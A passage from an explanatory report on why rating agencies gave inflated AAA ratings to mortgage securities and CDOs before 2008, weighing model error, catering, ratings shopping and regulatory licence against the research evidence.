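AAA tranches sold easily, but BBB tranches were harder to sell, so arrangers re-pooled them in CDOs. "So we created the investor," a Credit Suisse banker told a conference, according to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report.

In the second round of the two-loan example, the arranger pools the junior claim from one pair of loans with the junior claim from another. Each junior claim fails 19 percent of the time. A new senior claim on the pool fails only if both do, which happens 0.19 × 0.19 = 3.6 percent of the time if all four loans are independent. The new claim is then just over a third as likely to fail as one of the original loans, even though the junior claims behind it are each nearly twice as likely to fail.

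The earliest CDOs pooled the bonds of different companies. In the late 1990s, arrangers began to mix mortgages with aircraft leases, loans on mobile homes and mutual fund fees, expecting such different debts to fail at different times. Several of these kinds of debt did badly in the early 2000s. Many in the industry concluded that no manager could be an expert in so many fields, and turned to mortgage securities, which they believed they understood. This removed much of the variety that had been the argument for re-pooling. CDOs backed by structured securities rose from 2.6 percent of all CDOs by value in 1998 to 55 percent in 2006, according to Moody's figures cited by Coval and colleagues.

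The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission traced what happened to the tranches of one Citigroup mortgage security. Most of those rated below AAA went into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). One buyer was Kleros Real Estate Funding III, a CDO arranged by the Swiss bank UBS. Kleros III also held junior tranches of many other mortgage securities. Most of the bonds it issued were rated AAA, and at least half of the rest went into other CDOs. Before long, CDOs were buying nearly all the BBB tranches on the market.

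This changed who checked the loans. In the 1990s, specialist bond insurers had often analysed mortgage deals before guaranteeing them. CDO managers outbid other buyers for the lower tranches, and many of them had a background in derivatives and little experience of mortgages. Wing Chau, who ran two firms that managed CDOs, told the Commission that the stability of past ratings had "lulled" investors, including Chau. A co-head of the CDO business at Deutsche Bank said it was not the bank's job to decide whether the agencies' assumptions were right. Although these buyers and sellers were professionals, they behaved much like the trusting investors in Bolton and colleagues' model. Yet, as the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations noted, S&P warned users in its standard disclaimer that they "should not rely on any credit rating" in making an investment decision.

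### Why re-pooling multiplies mistakes about correlation

Suppose a pool has ten loans, each with a 5 percent chance of default, and one of its tranches fails if three or more of the loans default. If defaults are independent, the tranche fails 1.2 percent of the time. An arranger puts ten such tranches, each from a different pool, into a CDO whose senior claim fails if three or more of the tranches fail. If the tranches also fail independently, the senior claim fails 0.017 percent of the time, or about once in 5,800.

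Now suppose that 5 percent is the right average, but there is a one-in-ten chance of a housing slump in which 14 percent of loans default. Otherwise, 4 percent default. The tranche then fails 2.1 percent of the time, nearly twice as often as the agency calculated, and the CDO's senior claim fails 1.9 percent of the time, more than 100 times as often as calculated.

The senior claim is so much more sensitive because its safety depends almost entirely on the assumption that the tranches will not fail together. In a slump, each tranche has a 15 percent chance of failing, and the chance that at least three of the ten fail is 19 percent. The first round of pooling has already spread out the bad luck of individual borrowers, so the tranches mostly carry the risk of a general slump, which a second round of pooling cannot spread.

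Coval and colleagues simulated a more realistic structure of 40 pools, each containing 100 bonds rated just below investment grade. Each bond had a 5 percent chance of defaulting over five years and would recover half its value if it did. They assumed a correlation of 0.2 between bonds in the same pool and zero between bonds in different pools. The middle tranche of each pool, which absorbed losses between 6 and 12 percent, earned a BBB−. The top tranche, 88 percent of the pool, earned an AAA. They then combined the 40 middle tranches into a second-round CDO and divided it in the same way. 94 percent of this CDO earned an AAA, although it held nothing rated above BBB−.

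They then changed one assumption at a time and rated the tranches again. The grades below leave out pluses and minuses.

| Actual conditions | Top tranche, first round | Middle tranche, second round | Top tranche, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| Correlation within pools 0.4 | A | B | AAA |
| Correlation within pools 0.6 | BBB | C | AAA |
| Default probability 7.5% | AAA | BBB | AAA |
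| Default probability 10% | A | Below the scale | AAA |
| Default probability 12.5% | BBB | Below the scale | B |

The losses differed more than one would expect from the grades. When the default probability doubled to 10 percent, the top tranche in the first round lost only 0.01 percent of its expected payoff, while the middle tranche in the second round lost half. A small loss can lower a tranche's rating by several grades because the grades at the top of the scale are so close together. On Fitch's scale for corporate bonds, all ten investment grades fit between annual default rates of 0.02 and 0.75 percent.

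The last column probably makes re-pooling look safer than it was. The top tranche survives higher correlation within the pools because the simulation still treats the 40 pools as unrelated. Real CDOs held RMBS with loans from the same regions and years. If a slump had hit all 40 pools equally, even the top tranche of the second-round CDO would have been little safer than the BBB− tranches inside it. The parameters do not describe any actual deal, so the simulation is better evidence of how errors grow than of how large the agencies' errors were.

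Even a correct rating estimates only how likely a security is to fail, or how much it is likely to lose, and investors also needed to know in what economic conditions it would fail. A company may go bankrupt in a good year because of its own mistakes, but the senior tranche of a large pool fails mainly when the whole economy is in trouble and its owner is losing money elsewhere too. Coval and colleagues argue that investors should have demanded a much higher return for this risk than they got. Structured securities used the same rating letters as corporate bonds, so investors could easily mistake the two for equivalents.

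### Designing a deal around the model

The agencies disclosed their CDO models. Fitch offered a spreadsheet version of its model for download, and Moody's and S&P had similar toolkits. All three used versions of the same method, known as a copula. The program draws a random score for each asset and records a default whenever the score falls below a cutoff based on the asset's default probability. The scores are correlated to a chosen degree to represent the tendency of assets to default together.

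When a rating agency publishes its model, outsiders can check it and honest arrangers can avoid wasted work. But arrangers can also use it to make the AAA tranche as large as the model allows, leaving no margin for error. They can look for assets whose risk the model underestimates, because these pay more interest for the same rating. A pool chosen this way will tend to be worse than the model predicts, even if the model is right on average. A similar bias arises when an issuer picks the best of several honest ratings, but here the arranger needs only one agency.

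Arrangers could change a security to get a higher rating more easily than ordinary borrowers could change their businesses. An airline, for example, cannot change its business in a week. According to the trade magazine CFO, the SEC said in its 2008 report that this flexibility and the arranger's influence over which agencies to hire could both make the conflict of interest worse. In 2005, however, a committee of central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements had found no fundamental difference between rating structured products and rating bonds, and expected concern for reputation to restrain the agencies in both cases.

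An agency normally got its full fee only if it issued the rating, and a few large clients supplied most of the deals. In the SEC's sample of 642 deals, 12 of the 22 arrangers of subprime RMBS accounted for 80 percent of that business.

The combined annual revenue of the three large rating agencies rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of fees for rating complex securities, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Structured products brought in 44 percent of Moody's revenue in 2006, compared with 32 percent from corporate bonds.

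The SEC found that the agencies had struggled with the growing number and complexity of deals, and that none had specific written procedures for rating RMBS and CDOs. Gary Witt, a former managing director at Moody's, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2010 that the firm had not devoted "nearly enough resources to get the ratings right", but that the CDO ratings had not seemed wrong at the time. A shortage of analysts makes ratings more likely to be too high or too low. It biases them upward if analysts who look less hard mainly miss bad news, as in Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model, or if arrangers look for the mistakes that favour them.

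### Warnings inside the agencies

Investigators published many internal emails from the rating agencies. In May 2004, an S&P employee reported that the firm had "just lost a huge Mizuho RMBS deal to Moody's" because of its rating criteria, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. In December 2006, a manager in one agency's CDO group hoped that colleagues would be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters". In April 2007, an analyst at the same agency complained that its model missed half the risk of a deal and added that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

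The 2004 email is useful evidence about the business because it records a client moving to a competitor over standards. The other two show what one manager and one analyst thought, but not how many tranches were misrated or by how much. Investigators also naturally published the most striking messages from a large archive. By contrast, Weill (2010), in *Testimony of Nicolas Weill*, gave the Commission Moody's official account, which was that in early 2007 the firm believed the RMBS it had rated were sufficiently protected against losses. Weill had been in charge of monitoring those ratings in 2007, and neither he nor the firm had any reason to admit otherwise.

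In a speech in June 2007, Robert Rodriguez, the head of the investment firm First Pacific Advisors, described a conference call with Fitch three months earlier. Fitch's staff said their model assumed that house prices would keep rising by a low or mid single-digit percentage each year, as they had for 50 years. They said the model would start to break down if prices stayed flat. If prices fell by 1 or 2 percent a year for a long period, it would break down completely, and the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches. This is an investor's account, but it is specific, and Rodriguez gave it before the worst of the downgrades. The staff's openness with an investor suggests that they were not knowingly hiding the model's weakness.

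In May 2008, Moody's acknowledged that it had given AAA ratings to billions of dollars of structured products because of a programming mistake in one of its models.

Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept many of the top tranches of the CDOs they arranged and lost heavily on them. Keeping them suggests that at least some people at these banks trusted the ratings. But the employees who put the deals together earned bonuses based on deal volume, so the banks' losses are weak evidence of what those employees believed.

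The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations attributed the top ratings to competition for market share, pressure from banks, inaccurate models, inadequate resources, and rules that limited some institutions to highly rated securities. Its documents support each of these causes but cannot show how much each contributed.

### The downgrades of 2007 and 2008

Mortgage defaults began to rise sharply in 2006. In July 2007, Moody's and S&P downgraded hundreds of subprime RMBS within a few days. These were a small fraction of the more than 10,000 RMBS that each agency had rated in 2006 and 2007. The downgrades still shocked investors, who were used to few downgrades of investment-grade securities, and the resale market for subprime securities collapsed.

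CDO downgrades followed in October. Over 2007, Moody's downgraded 31 percent of all the tranches it had rated in CDOs of asset-backed securities, and 14 percent of those it had initially rated AAA. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that S&P took action on more than 6,300 RMBS and 1,900 CDOs on a single day in January 2008. Those counts include securities that S&P only placed on watch for a possible downgrade, so they overstate the number of downgrades.

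The most extreme figures come from the last deals before the collapse. Of 30 AAA tranches in CDOs of asset-backed securities that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, 27 had fallen to junk (below investment grade) by July 2008. An index of 20 subprime RMBS tranches, originally rated BBB and backed by loans from the first half of 2007, had an average rating of CCC by August 2008. It traded at about 5 cents on the dollar, down from a peak above 98. CDOs made from tranches like these had almost no chance of surviving, which is consistent with the re-pooling example. These figures don't represent mortgage securities in general, because the first covers only one bank's deals from the worst year and the second covers only tranches near the bottom of the ranking.

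By 2010, Moody's and S&P had cut many AAA ratings on mortgage securities to junk. Each downgrade was a revised forecast, and investors' eventual losses are a separate measure of how wrong the original ratings were.

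## Whether fees inflated the ratings

At least four things could explain why so many AAA ratings collapsed. Agencies may have relaxed their standards to win or keep clients, a practice economists call catering. Issuers may have shopped for the best of several honest ratings. The agencies may have trusted models that understated the risk. Or the models may have been reasonable, but house prices fell further than a careful analyst could have foreseen.

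All four explanations predict that highly rated securities would fail in 2007 and 2008, so researchers cannot distinguish between them from the failures alone. They have to look at which ratings failed, what the agencies knew when they issued them, and which clients benefited.

| Explanation | What the evidence should show |
|---|---|
| Catering | An agency is more generous when a client brings it more business or when a competitor would be more lenient |
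| Shopping | Each agency keeps to its own standards, and securities with one published rating do worse than those with several |
| Honest model error | Information available at the time predicts which ratings will fail, but a client's importance to the agency does not |
| Unforeseeable shock | Nothing known at the time predicts which ratings will fail |

These tests compare clients with one another, so they would not detect a relaxation of standards that applied equally to every client. If the agencies did relax their standards this way, the result would look like an honest modelling error.

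### Mortgage ratings during the boom

*MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) provides the broadest evidence on RMBS. It covers 3,144 deals issued between 2001 and 2007, which contained 12.1 million loans and made up nearly 90 percent of the market for subprime and Alt-A securities. Alt-A borrowers had better credit records than subprime borrowers but often gave little proof of their income.

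The researchers measured how generous a rating was by the deal's subordination, the share of the deal that ranks below the AAA tranches. If $850 million of a $1 billion deal is rated AAA, subordination is 15 percent. For a given pool of loans, lower subordination means a more generous rating.

To estimate each pool's risk, they built a simple model of mortgage defaults using credit scores, loan sizes relative to house values, recent local house prices and other information the agencies also used. They re-estimated the model for each six months of deals using only earlier data, so it did not benefit from hindsight.

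The model's predicted default rate rose sharply in 2006 and 2007, but subordination hardly changed. Ashcraft and colleagues found that risk-adjusted subordination fell by 13 percentage points for subprime deals and 3 points for Alt-A deals between early 2005 and mid-2007. Average subordination over the whole period was about 18 percent for subprime deals and 7 percent for Alt-A, so these declines were large. Slowing house-price growth, which made new loans riskier, accounted for about half of the fall, and weaker lending standards accounted for much of the rest.

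An unforeseeable shock cannot be the whole explanation, because even among deals issued in the same quarter, those with visibly riskier loans did worse than their ratings implied. When two deals had the same shares of AAA and investment-grade securities, the one with a 10 percent higher predicted default rate had 8 to 15 percent more early defaults. Deals with many poorly documented loans did even worse.

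These patterns held in every year from 2001, including years whose deals the crisis barely affected. In almost every year, the simple model predicted early defaults better than subordination did. The comparison is a little unfair to the agencies, because the researchers designed their model to predict early defaults, whereas a rating concerns the whole life of a security. A weakness that persists in both quiet and boom years looks more like a mistake in the agencies' models than a response to unusually high fees, though issuers who noticed it could have exploited it in any year.

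The fall in standards after 2004 is harder to interpret. It coincided with the peak in new deals, as the models of catering predict, but standards had risen from 2001 to 2004, when the market was also growing. Ashcraft and colleagues suggest that the agencies may have been slow to learn. Deals from 2001 and 2002 had many early defaults and those from 2003 to 2005 had few, so an agency that relied on recent experience would have tightened its standards and then loosened them, regardless of its fees. Ashcraft and colleagues describe their evidence on incentives as inconclusive.

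Testimony from Frank Raiter, a former head of residential mortgage ratings at S&P, suggests that model error and fees may be hard to separate. Raiter told the Senate that S&P repeatedly delayed a new model in 2004 and 2005 and never fully adopted it. He said the model was based on more loans and more recent defaults, and he believed it would have made deals containing the worst loans unprofitable. Analysts who used the old model could have been sincere while their managers had a commercial reason not to replace it. But this is one former employee's account, and cost or inertia could also explain the delay.

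The agencies said in their defence that they had responded to the growing risk. Michael Kanef of Moody's told the Senate in 2007 that the firm had raised its loss estimates and the protection it required on subprime pools by about 30 percent between 2003 and 2006. Data on average subordination partly support this, since it rose until the end of 2004, but it then levelled off as the loans were getting worse.

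The agencies' claim that the housing slump surprised everyone has more support. The researchers' own model, using only information available at the time, also predicted far fewer defaults on the last deals than occurred. Other work they cite found that such models account for the rise in defaults reasonably well once they include actual house prices. The unexpected fall in prices therefore explains much of the overall level of defaults, but not why visibly riskier deals got such generous ratings.

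### Clients who brought more business

If fees influenced ratings, an agency should have given its most valuable clients more generous ratings. Efing and Hau (2015) tested this in *Structured Debt Ratings* on 672 deals issued between 1999 and 2011. For each deal, they added up all the securitisation business the issuer did with each agency in the year around the issue date. They also combined the ratings of the deal's tranches into one score, which was the extra interest investors typically demanded for that mix of ratings. A lower score means more generous ratings.

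Issuers often divided their business unevenly among the rating agencies. Bank of America, for example, gave S&P 76 percent more business than it gave Fitch. Efing and Hau could therefore check whether the same issuer got better ratings from the agency it gave more business, after allowing for the quality of the loans and the protection built into the deal.

The study found that ratings were more favorable when the agency and issuer shared more business. An increase of one standard deviation in shared business improved the score by 41 percent. Since the average score was 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), the improvement was about 4 basis points, or $400,000 a year in interest on a $1 billion deal. The effect was more than twice as strong for deals issued between 2004 and 2006 as for those issued before the boom or after the crisis, and it was stronger for deals with many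 tranches. It appeared at all three large agencies but was weakest at Moody's.

All but 52 of the deals were European, so they are weak evidence about American subprime securities. The effect also appeared in a larger sample of 4,337 deals, but most of those lacked some of the data on loan quality or protection.

The other problem is the direction of cause and effect. An issuer may give more business to an agency whose honest methods happen to suit its loans. This would be shopping, and it would produce the same correlation. But Efing and Hau cite evidence that fits catering better. Hau, Langfield and Marques-Ibanez found that banks that brought an agency more securitisation business also received better ratings of their own creditworthiness from it. An honest difference in how agencies rate mortgages would not explain the banks' own better ratings.

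He, Qian and Strahan (2011), in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, used the prices of American mortgage securities sold between 2000 and 2006 to test whether rating agencies favoured large issuers. In the boom years of 2004 to 2006, investors demanded a premium about 10 percent higher on tranches from issuers with a large market share than on similarly rated tranches from small issuers, a difference of roughly 15 basis points on an average premium of 147. They found no significant difference outside the boom. By April 2009, the prices of the large issuers' boom-year tranches had also fallen about 10 percent more than those of the small issuers.

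Some investors thus seem to have suspected that large issuers' ratings were too generous. But even if they were right, the agencies may not have been catering to those issuers. Large issuers may have used worse loans whose faults the agencies honestly missed, and He and colleagues could not observe every aspect of loan quality. When the researchers allowed for fixed differences between issuers, the difference in initial yields remained, but the extra fall in prices remained only for tranches rated below AAA.

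Other evidence suggests that investors still relied on ratings too much. *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2011) found that prices closely followed ratings even after controlling for many characteristics of the loans and securities. The part of the ratings that these characteristics did not explain was much less useful for predicting defaults. These preliminary results suggest that an overly generous rating raised a security's price by more than the information in the rating justified.

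### Separating catering from shopping

*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) is the most direct comparison of catering and shopping. It starts with 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. If issuers were hiding bad ratings, a CDO with AAA ratings from both Moody's and S&P should have been safer than a CDO with only one of those ratings, because the missing rating was probably poor.

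Investors seem to have reasoned this way, since they demanded about 5 basis points more on CDOs with a single rating. Yet those CDOs were less likely to have an event of default, which occurs when a CDO misses an interest payment or breaks certain other terms. After adjusting for the type of CDO, the year of issue and the initial yield, the researchers found that the odds of such an event were only 37 percent as high as for CDOs with both ratings.

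This counts against the shopping explanation but does not refute it. Only 11 percent of the CDOs had a single rating, and Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that issuers may have sought two ratings mainly for their weaker deals. The agencies also disagreed so rarely that issuers had little to hide, which is a stronger reason to doubt that shopping explains the AAA ratings on CDOs. About 85 percent of AAA-rated CDO capital had ratings from both agencies. Among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, both gave AAA ratings to 96 percent of the capital.

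Although the agencies gave these identical grades, they disagreed considerably about risk. The researchers obtained the assumptions that both agencies had used for 716 CDOs. On the same deal, the agencies' estimates of default probability differed by an average of 30 percent, and their estimates of default correlation differed by an average of 57 percent. If entered into the same model, these differences would change the size of the AAA tranche by an average of 6 percent of the deal.

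The agencies reached the same grades by departing from their models. If S&P's model allowed 70 percent of a deal to be rated AAA and Moody's allowed 80 percent, S&P exceeded its own model's figure by about 7 percentage points more than it would have if the two models had agreed. When Moody's model was stricter by the same amount, Moody's exceeded its own model's figure by about 3.5 points more. An agency that kept to its own standards would have had no reason to move towards its competitor.

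CDOs with larger upward adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. An adjustment one standard deviation larger raised the odds of a more severe downgrade by 93 percent or more at S&P and by 32 to 42 percent at Moody's. S&P also tended to cut its rating further than Moody's did on deals whose assets it had originally judged riskier than Moody's had. These results count against the possibility that S&P's analysts had a legitimate reason to depart from their model, such as information that it left out but that Moody's took into account. If they had, the extra AAA should have been no riskier than the rest.

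The measurements are imperfect because the researchers had to reconstruct the results of Moody's model, which Moody's does not publish. Each agency's model result is also used to calculate both the size of its adjustment and the gap between the two agencies, so errors in measuring that result could create a spurious correlation between the adjustment and the gap. But the researchers found a similar relationship when they compared only the agencies' assumptions about the assets, so such errors are unlikely to explain the whole correlation.

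S&P also tended to approve less AAA debt than its model allowed when Moody's model was stricter, even though it was under no competitive pressure to match Moody's. Griffin and colleagues suggest that bankers designed deals around Moody's limits, and actual AAA tranches were closer in size to what Moody's model allowed than to what S&P's allowed.

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that one agency often gave AAA ratings to more of a CDO than its main model allowed. The adjustments were largest where the model allowed the least, and the CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. The quality of the CDO's manager and other likely reasons did not explain the adjustments. The adjustments alone could reflect bad judgement, but the comparison with a competitor's model makes catering to issuers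 more plausible.

Fitch's growth as a competitor in corporate bond ratings provides another test. Griffin and colleagues report that Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that competition from Fitch made ratings by Moody's and S&P less accurate and more generous, and found no support for shopping. Shopping alone would not change the standards of Moody's or S&P, so this result favours catering. However, other changes in the market may have coincided with Fitch's growth, and banks could not redesign companies to suit a rating model, as they could with CDOs. The evidence on corporate bonds is also mixed, since Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann found some shopping near the investment-grade boundary.

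The evidence for ratings shopping is clearer in the lower tranches of mortgage securities. Jie He and colleagues found that investors demanded a premium about 9 percent higher on tranches below AAA with one rating than on those with three. Mandel (2020), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, quotes a study that found single-rated mortgage tranches below AAA also had much higher losses. Issuers had less scope to publish only one good rating for the safest tranches, because at least two agencies rated the senior tranches in more than 99 percent of the deals that Ashcraft and colleagues studied. An issuer could still choose the two most favourable of three agencies.

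### Two teams in the same agency

An agency's ratings staff dealt with the banks and helped bring in business, while its surveillance staff monitored CDOs after their sale. In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang compared the two teams' figures for 355 CDOs issued between 2002 and 2007. Both teams used the same model, and the first surveillance report came within 180 days of the rating.

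The surveillance team was more pessimistic. Its figures implied a default correlation about 15 percent higher on average. It put asset quality at least one notch lower for 37 percent of CDOs and at least one notch higher for only 10 percent. Its higher correlation figures helped predict later downgrades, so the team was not just being too cautious.

CDOs were often still buying assets when they were rated, which might also have made an honest ratings team more optimistic. But the differences remained for CDOs that had already bought nearly all their assets and for those issued before the mortgage market deteriorated in 2007. Using the surveillance team's figures, Griffin and Tang estimate that about 20 percent of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's own test for that grade. The agency had not downgraded those tranches by the date of the surveillance report.

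This comparison comes close to isolating the influence of business on ratings, because the agency, model and securities are the same. It does not rule out that the surveillance staff were better analysts, although Griffin and Tang report a common perception that the ratings staff were better paid and had more colleagues. The data also come from only one agency.

The effect on the size of the AAA tranches was modest. The model calculates the share of the pool that could default in conditions severe enough to test an AAA rating. The ratings team's figure averaged 32.5 percent, and the surveillance team's averaged 1.6 percentage points higher. If the AAA tranche can cover only the remaining assets, the surveillance team's figures would have reduced it by an average of 1.6 percent of the deal.

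### The defence of the ratings

Downgrades and market prices may exaggerate how bad the ratings were. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) instead compares ratings with the payments investors received on RMBS without a government-agency guarantee. By 2013, AAA securities had lost 2.3 percent on average, and subprime AAA securities had done particularly well. Most losses fell on a small share of the securities, and the paper describes the misrating of AAA securities as modest. NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* (2018) presents these results as challenging the common view that the agencies' failure to recognise mortgage risk helped trigger the crisis.

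These losses were far smaller than prices had implied. According to Ashcraft and colleagues, an index based on AAA tranches of subprime deals from the second half of 2006 traded at 34 percent of face value in October 2009. The index covered the AAA tranches last in line for repayment, but the gap still suggests that panic and a shortage of buyers had pushed prices well below what the payments would justify.

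Ratings can be inflated even when AAA tranches lose little. Suppose an agency rates 80 percent of a pool AAA and the pool then loses 22 percent of its value. The lower tranches absorb the first 20 percent, and the AAA tranches bear the remaining 2 percent of the pool, which is 2.5 percent of their own value. If the agency had rated only 75 percent of the pool AAA, those tranches would have lost nothing. Overstating the AAA share by 5 percentage points can therefore cost AAA investors very little on average, even in a severe slump. Losses on RMBS are also not direct evidence about CDOs, which mostly bought the lower tranches.

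Another defence is that ratings still ranked securities correctly. In a policy paper that defends issuer payment, Mandel combined Moody's and S&P's records for RMBS and CDOs from 2006 and found that securities with higher initial ratings defaulted less often over the next ten years. The ratings therefore contained information, but they could still have been inflated, because raising every grade by three notches would leave the ranking unchanged.

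Ranking is also an easy test for structured securities, because an agency that knew nothing about the loans could still rank the tranches of a single deal by seniority. Comparing different deals is a better test, and Ashcraft and colleagues found that deals with more generous ratings generally had fewer early defaults, particularly among subprime deals. The ratings were informative but left out risk that a simple model could detect.

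Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, disputes on different grounds that fees caused the inflation. New subprime securities fell from $509 billion in 2006 to $27 billion in the second half of 2007 and almost nothing afterwards. S&P therefore had hardly any new subprime fees to win, but it kept many old ratings too high. In July 2008, analysts at the bank UBS predicted that 257 bonds in the main subprime indices would lose all their principal, and all of them eventually did. At the time of the prediction, S&P still rated 39 of them investment grade.

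Lucas attributes this to poor credit skills, arguing that decades of issuer fees had let S&P make money without being good at analysis, so removing the fees would not make its ratings accurate. Lucas worked on CDO research at UBS, whose forecasts are the benchmark here, and later at Moody's, an S&P competitor. But the eventual defaults bear out the UBS forecasts.

An agency can have reasons to protect old ratings even when no new fees are at stake. By downgrading rapidly, an agency would have effectively admitted that ratings it issued only a year or two earlier were badly wrong, which could have helped people suing it. S&P later paid $1.5 billion to settle a Department of Justice case. Agencies also believed that investors wanted stable ratings.

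S&P might also have feared losing other business from the same banks. Lucas replies that banks could not easily boycott S&P because many investors required its ratings, and that the banks' own analysts were already publishing gloomy forecasts. This answers the fear of a boycott well, but does not address S&P's interest in avoiding blame.

Griffin and colleagues found that S&P tended to downgrade CDOs further than Moody's did where S&P had originally seen more risk. S&P's analysts therefore had useful information from the start, which also counts against a simple lack of skill as the explanation for the high ratings. The evidence from 2007 to 2009 suggests that removing the prospect of new fees does not quickly make ratings accurate, but it is much weaker evidence of why the original ratings were too high.

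### How much each explanation accounts for

The fall in house prices probably explains most of the overall level of RMBS losses, because models built without hindsight also underestimated defaults and AAA investors eventually recovered nearly all their money on average. Model error explains much of the failure to distinguish risky deals from safer ones, since this failure already existed in 2001.

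Catering probably contributed to the decline in standards between 2005 and 2007. The 13-point fall in risk-adjusted subordination is a rough upper limit on how much catering loosened subprime ratings relative to 2004 standards, because some of the fall may reflect honest delay in updating the models. The measured favours to important clients were much smaller, but they exclude any favours that every client received. Shopping seems to have mattered mainly for ratings below AAA.

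Errors in rating the lower RMBS tranches had larger consequences in CDOs, because the agencies used those ratings to decide how much of each CDO could be AAA. A generous BBB rating on a mortgage tranche, whether it came from shopping, catering or a poor model, made a CDO that held the tranche look safer too.

The evidence of catering is stronger for CDOs, but catering on individual deals cannot explain most of the collapse. In the study of the two teams, the average difference in their correlation figures, which reflects how far the ratings team had stretched its assumptions, raised the odds of a more severe downgrade by about 9 percent. What a CDO owned mattered far more. CDOs that held asset-backed securities, including mortgage securities, had odds about 19 times as high as those that held mainly company loans and bonds.

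The ratings probably failed mainly because the agencies' models underestimated how many mortgage tranches would fail together in a housing slump. Reducing the AAA portion of a CDO by 2 or even 7 percentage points would have done little for its investors if nearly all the BBB tranches behind it failed. The housing slump set off those failures, but an agency could have allowed for one slump hitting all the tranches without predicting when it would come. Fees may have made the agencies slower to question their assumptions, an effect that studies comparing one deal with another cannot measure. Ratings shopping explains little about the AAA ratings on CDOs directly, because most had AAA ratings from both Moody's and S&P.

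## Ratings bought for the legal permission they confer

Many buyers of mortgage securities needed a high rating whether or not they believed it, because regulators limited what they could hold or made them hold more capital against lower-rated bonds. Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, uses the term "regulatory licence" for the legal benefit that a rating confers, apart from any information it carries.

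Partnoy illustrates the idea with an imaginary company that grades meat. At first, shoppers pay for its grades, through the price of the meat, only because the grades are accurate. Then the government forbids anyone to buy meat without a Grade A seal and approves a few companies to issue the seals. The company can now pass meat bulked out with fat and filler, and sellers will still pay, because they cannot sell without a seal. It still has to protect its reputation with the government department that approves it, but no longer with shoppers.

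In Lizzeri's model, an uninformative certificate has value only because buyers presume the worst about goods without one. If the certificate also confers a regulatory licence, it has value whatever buyers presume. The same could happen in any market where the law rewards certified sellers, including AI development under proposals to give certified developers legal protection.

### From bank rules to recognised agencies

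American regulators began to rely on ratings after the crash of 1929. In 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, let them value bonds rated BBB or better at the price they had paid, but made them write down part of the value of lower-rated bonds. A stricter ruling in February 1936 barred banks from buying speculative bonds and referred them to "recognized rating manuals" for the definition. More than 1,000 of about 2,000 publicly traded bond issues did not meet this standard.

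Bankers protested that the Comptroller had handed a public decision to private companies. The Comptroller replied that a bank's directors were still responsible for its investments. Until then agencies had rated bonds after their sale, but the ruling changed issuers' behavior by giving them a reason to get a rating beforehand.

The 1930s rules did not name particular agencies, so a new one could in principle compete. The SEC changed this with a rule it proposed in 1973 and adopted in 1975. Brokers had to hold capital against their bonds, and the rule tied the amount to ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", or NRSRO. The rule did not define the term, and Partnoy argues that it effectively froze the list of approved agencies.

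Other regulators then used the status in their own rules. By the 1990s, a money market fund could generally buy rated debt only if the debt had one of the two highest short-term grades, and an issuer with an investment-grade rating could register a bond for sale on a shorter form. Partnoy counts hundreds of such rules and decisions.

Partnoy points out that ratings grew in importance in the 1930s and again from the mid-1970s, when regulators were adding rules, but not much in between. The timing fits the theory, but both periods also followed waves of defaults, which would have made investors want more information about credit anyway. Partnoy's claim that ratings contain little or no information is too strong, since even mortgage ratings helped predict which deals would default.

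### What a AAA rating was worth to a bank

Bank capital is money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. It costs a bank more than borrowed money, so banks generally want to hold no more than they must. US rules set the minimum for each asset at its value times a risk weight times 8 percent.

In January 2002, regulators cut the risk weight on commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS) rated AAA or AA from 100 to 20 percent. CMBS are claims on loans for offices, shops, hotels and other business property. Stanton and Wallace (2012), in *CMBS Subordination, Ratings Inflation, and Regulatory-Capital Arbitrage*, list the old and new weights, which give the following capital requirements.

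| A bank's holding of $100 million | Capital required before 2002 | Capital required from 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| CMBS rated AAA or AA | $8 million | $1.6 million |
| CMBS rated A | $8 million | $4 million |
| CMBS rated BBB | $8 million | $8 million |
| CMBS rated BB | $16 million | $16 million |
| Most commercial mortgages held directly | $8 million | $8 million |

From 2002, a bank that bought $100 million of AAA securities instead of BBB ones needed $6.4 million less capital. If shareholders' money cost the bank 10 percentage points a year more than deposits, the AAA rating would save it $640,000 a year. The bank could accept a yield 0.64 percentage points lower on the AAA securities and be no worse off, before counting any difference in risk.

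Some reduction in the capital requirement is reasonable, because the lower tranches protect the AAA tranche from the first losses on the loans. But the requirement depended on the grade, not the amount of protection. If an agency agreed to enlarge the AAA tranche by $5 million and shrink the BBB tranche by the same amount, banks holding both would need $320,000 less capital against the same loans.

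### When an agency stops looking

*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) models how rules that favour highly rated securities affect the work a rating agency does. In the model, these rules always increase the volume of highly rated securities, but can make ratings either more or less informative. If the advantage is large enough, the agency no longer profits from gathering information and gives out high ratings without it.

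Suppose 100 issuers each need to raise $100 by selling a bond. Sixty of the bonds are worth $110 to investors and forty are worth $80. Only a rating agency can find out which is which, at a cost of $2 per bond. The agency has no competitors, so it can charge issuers everything they gain from a rating.

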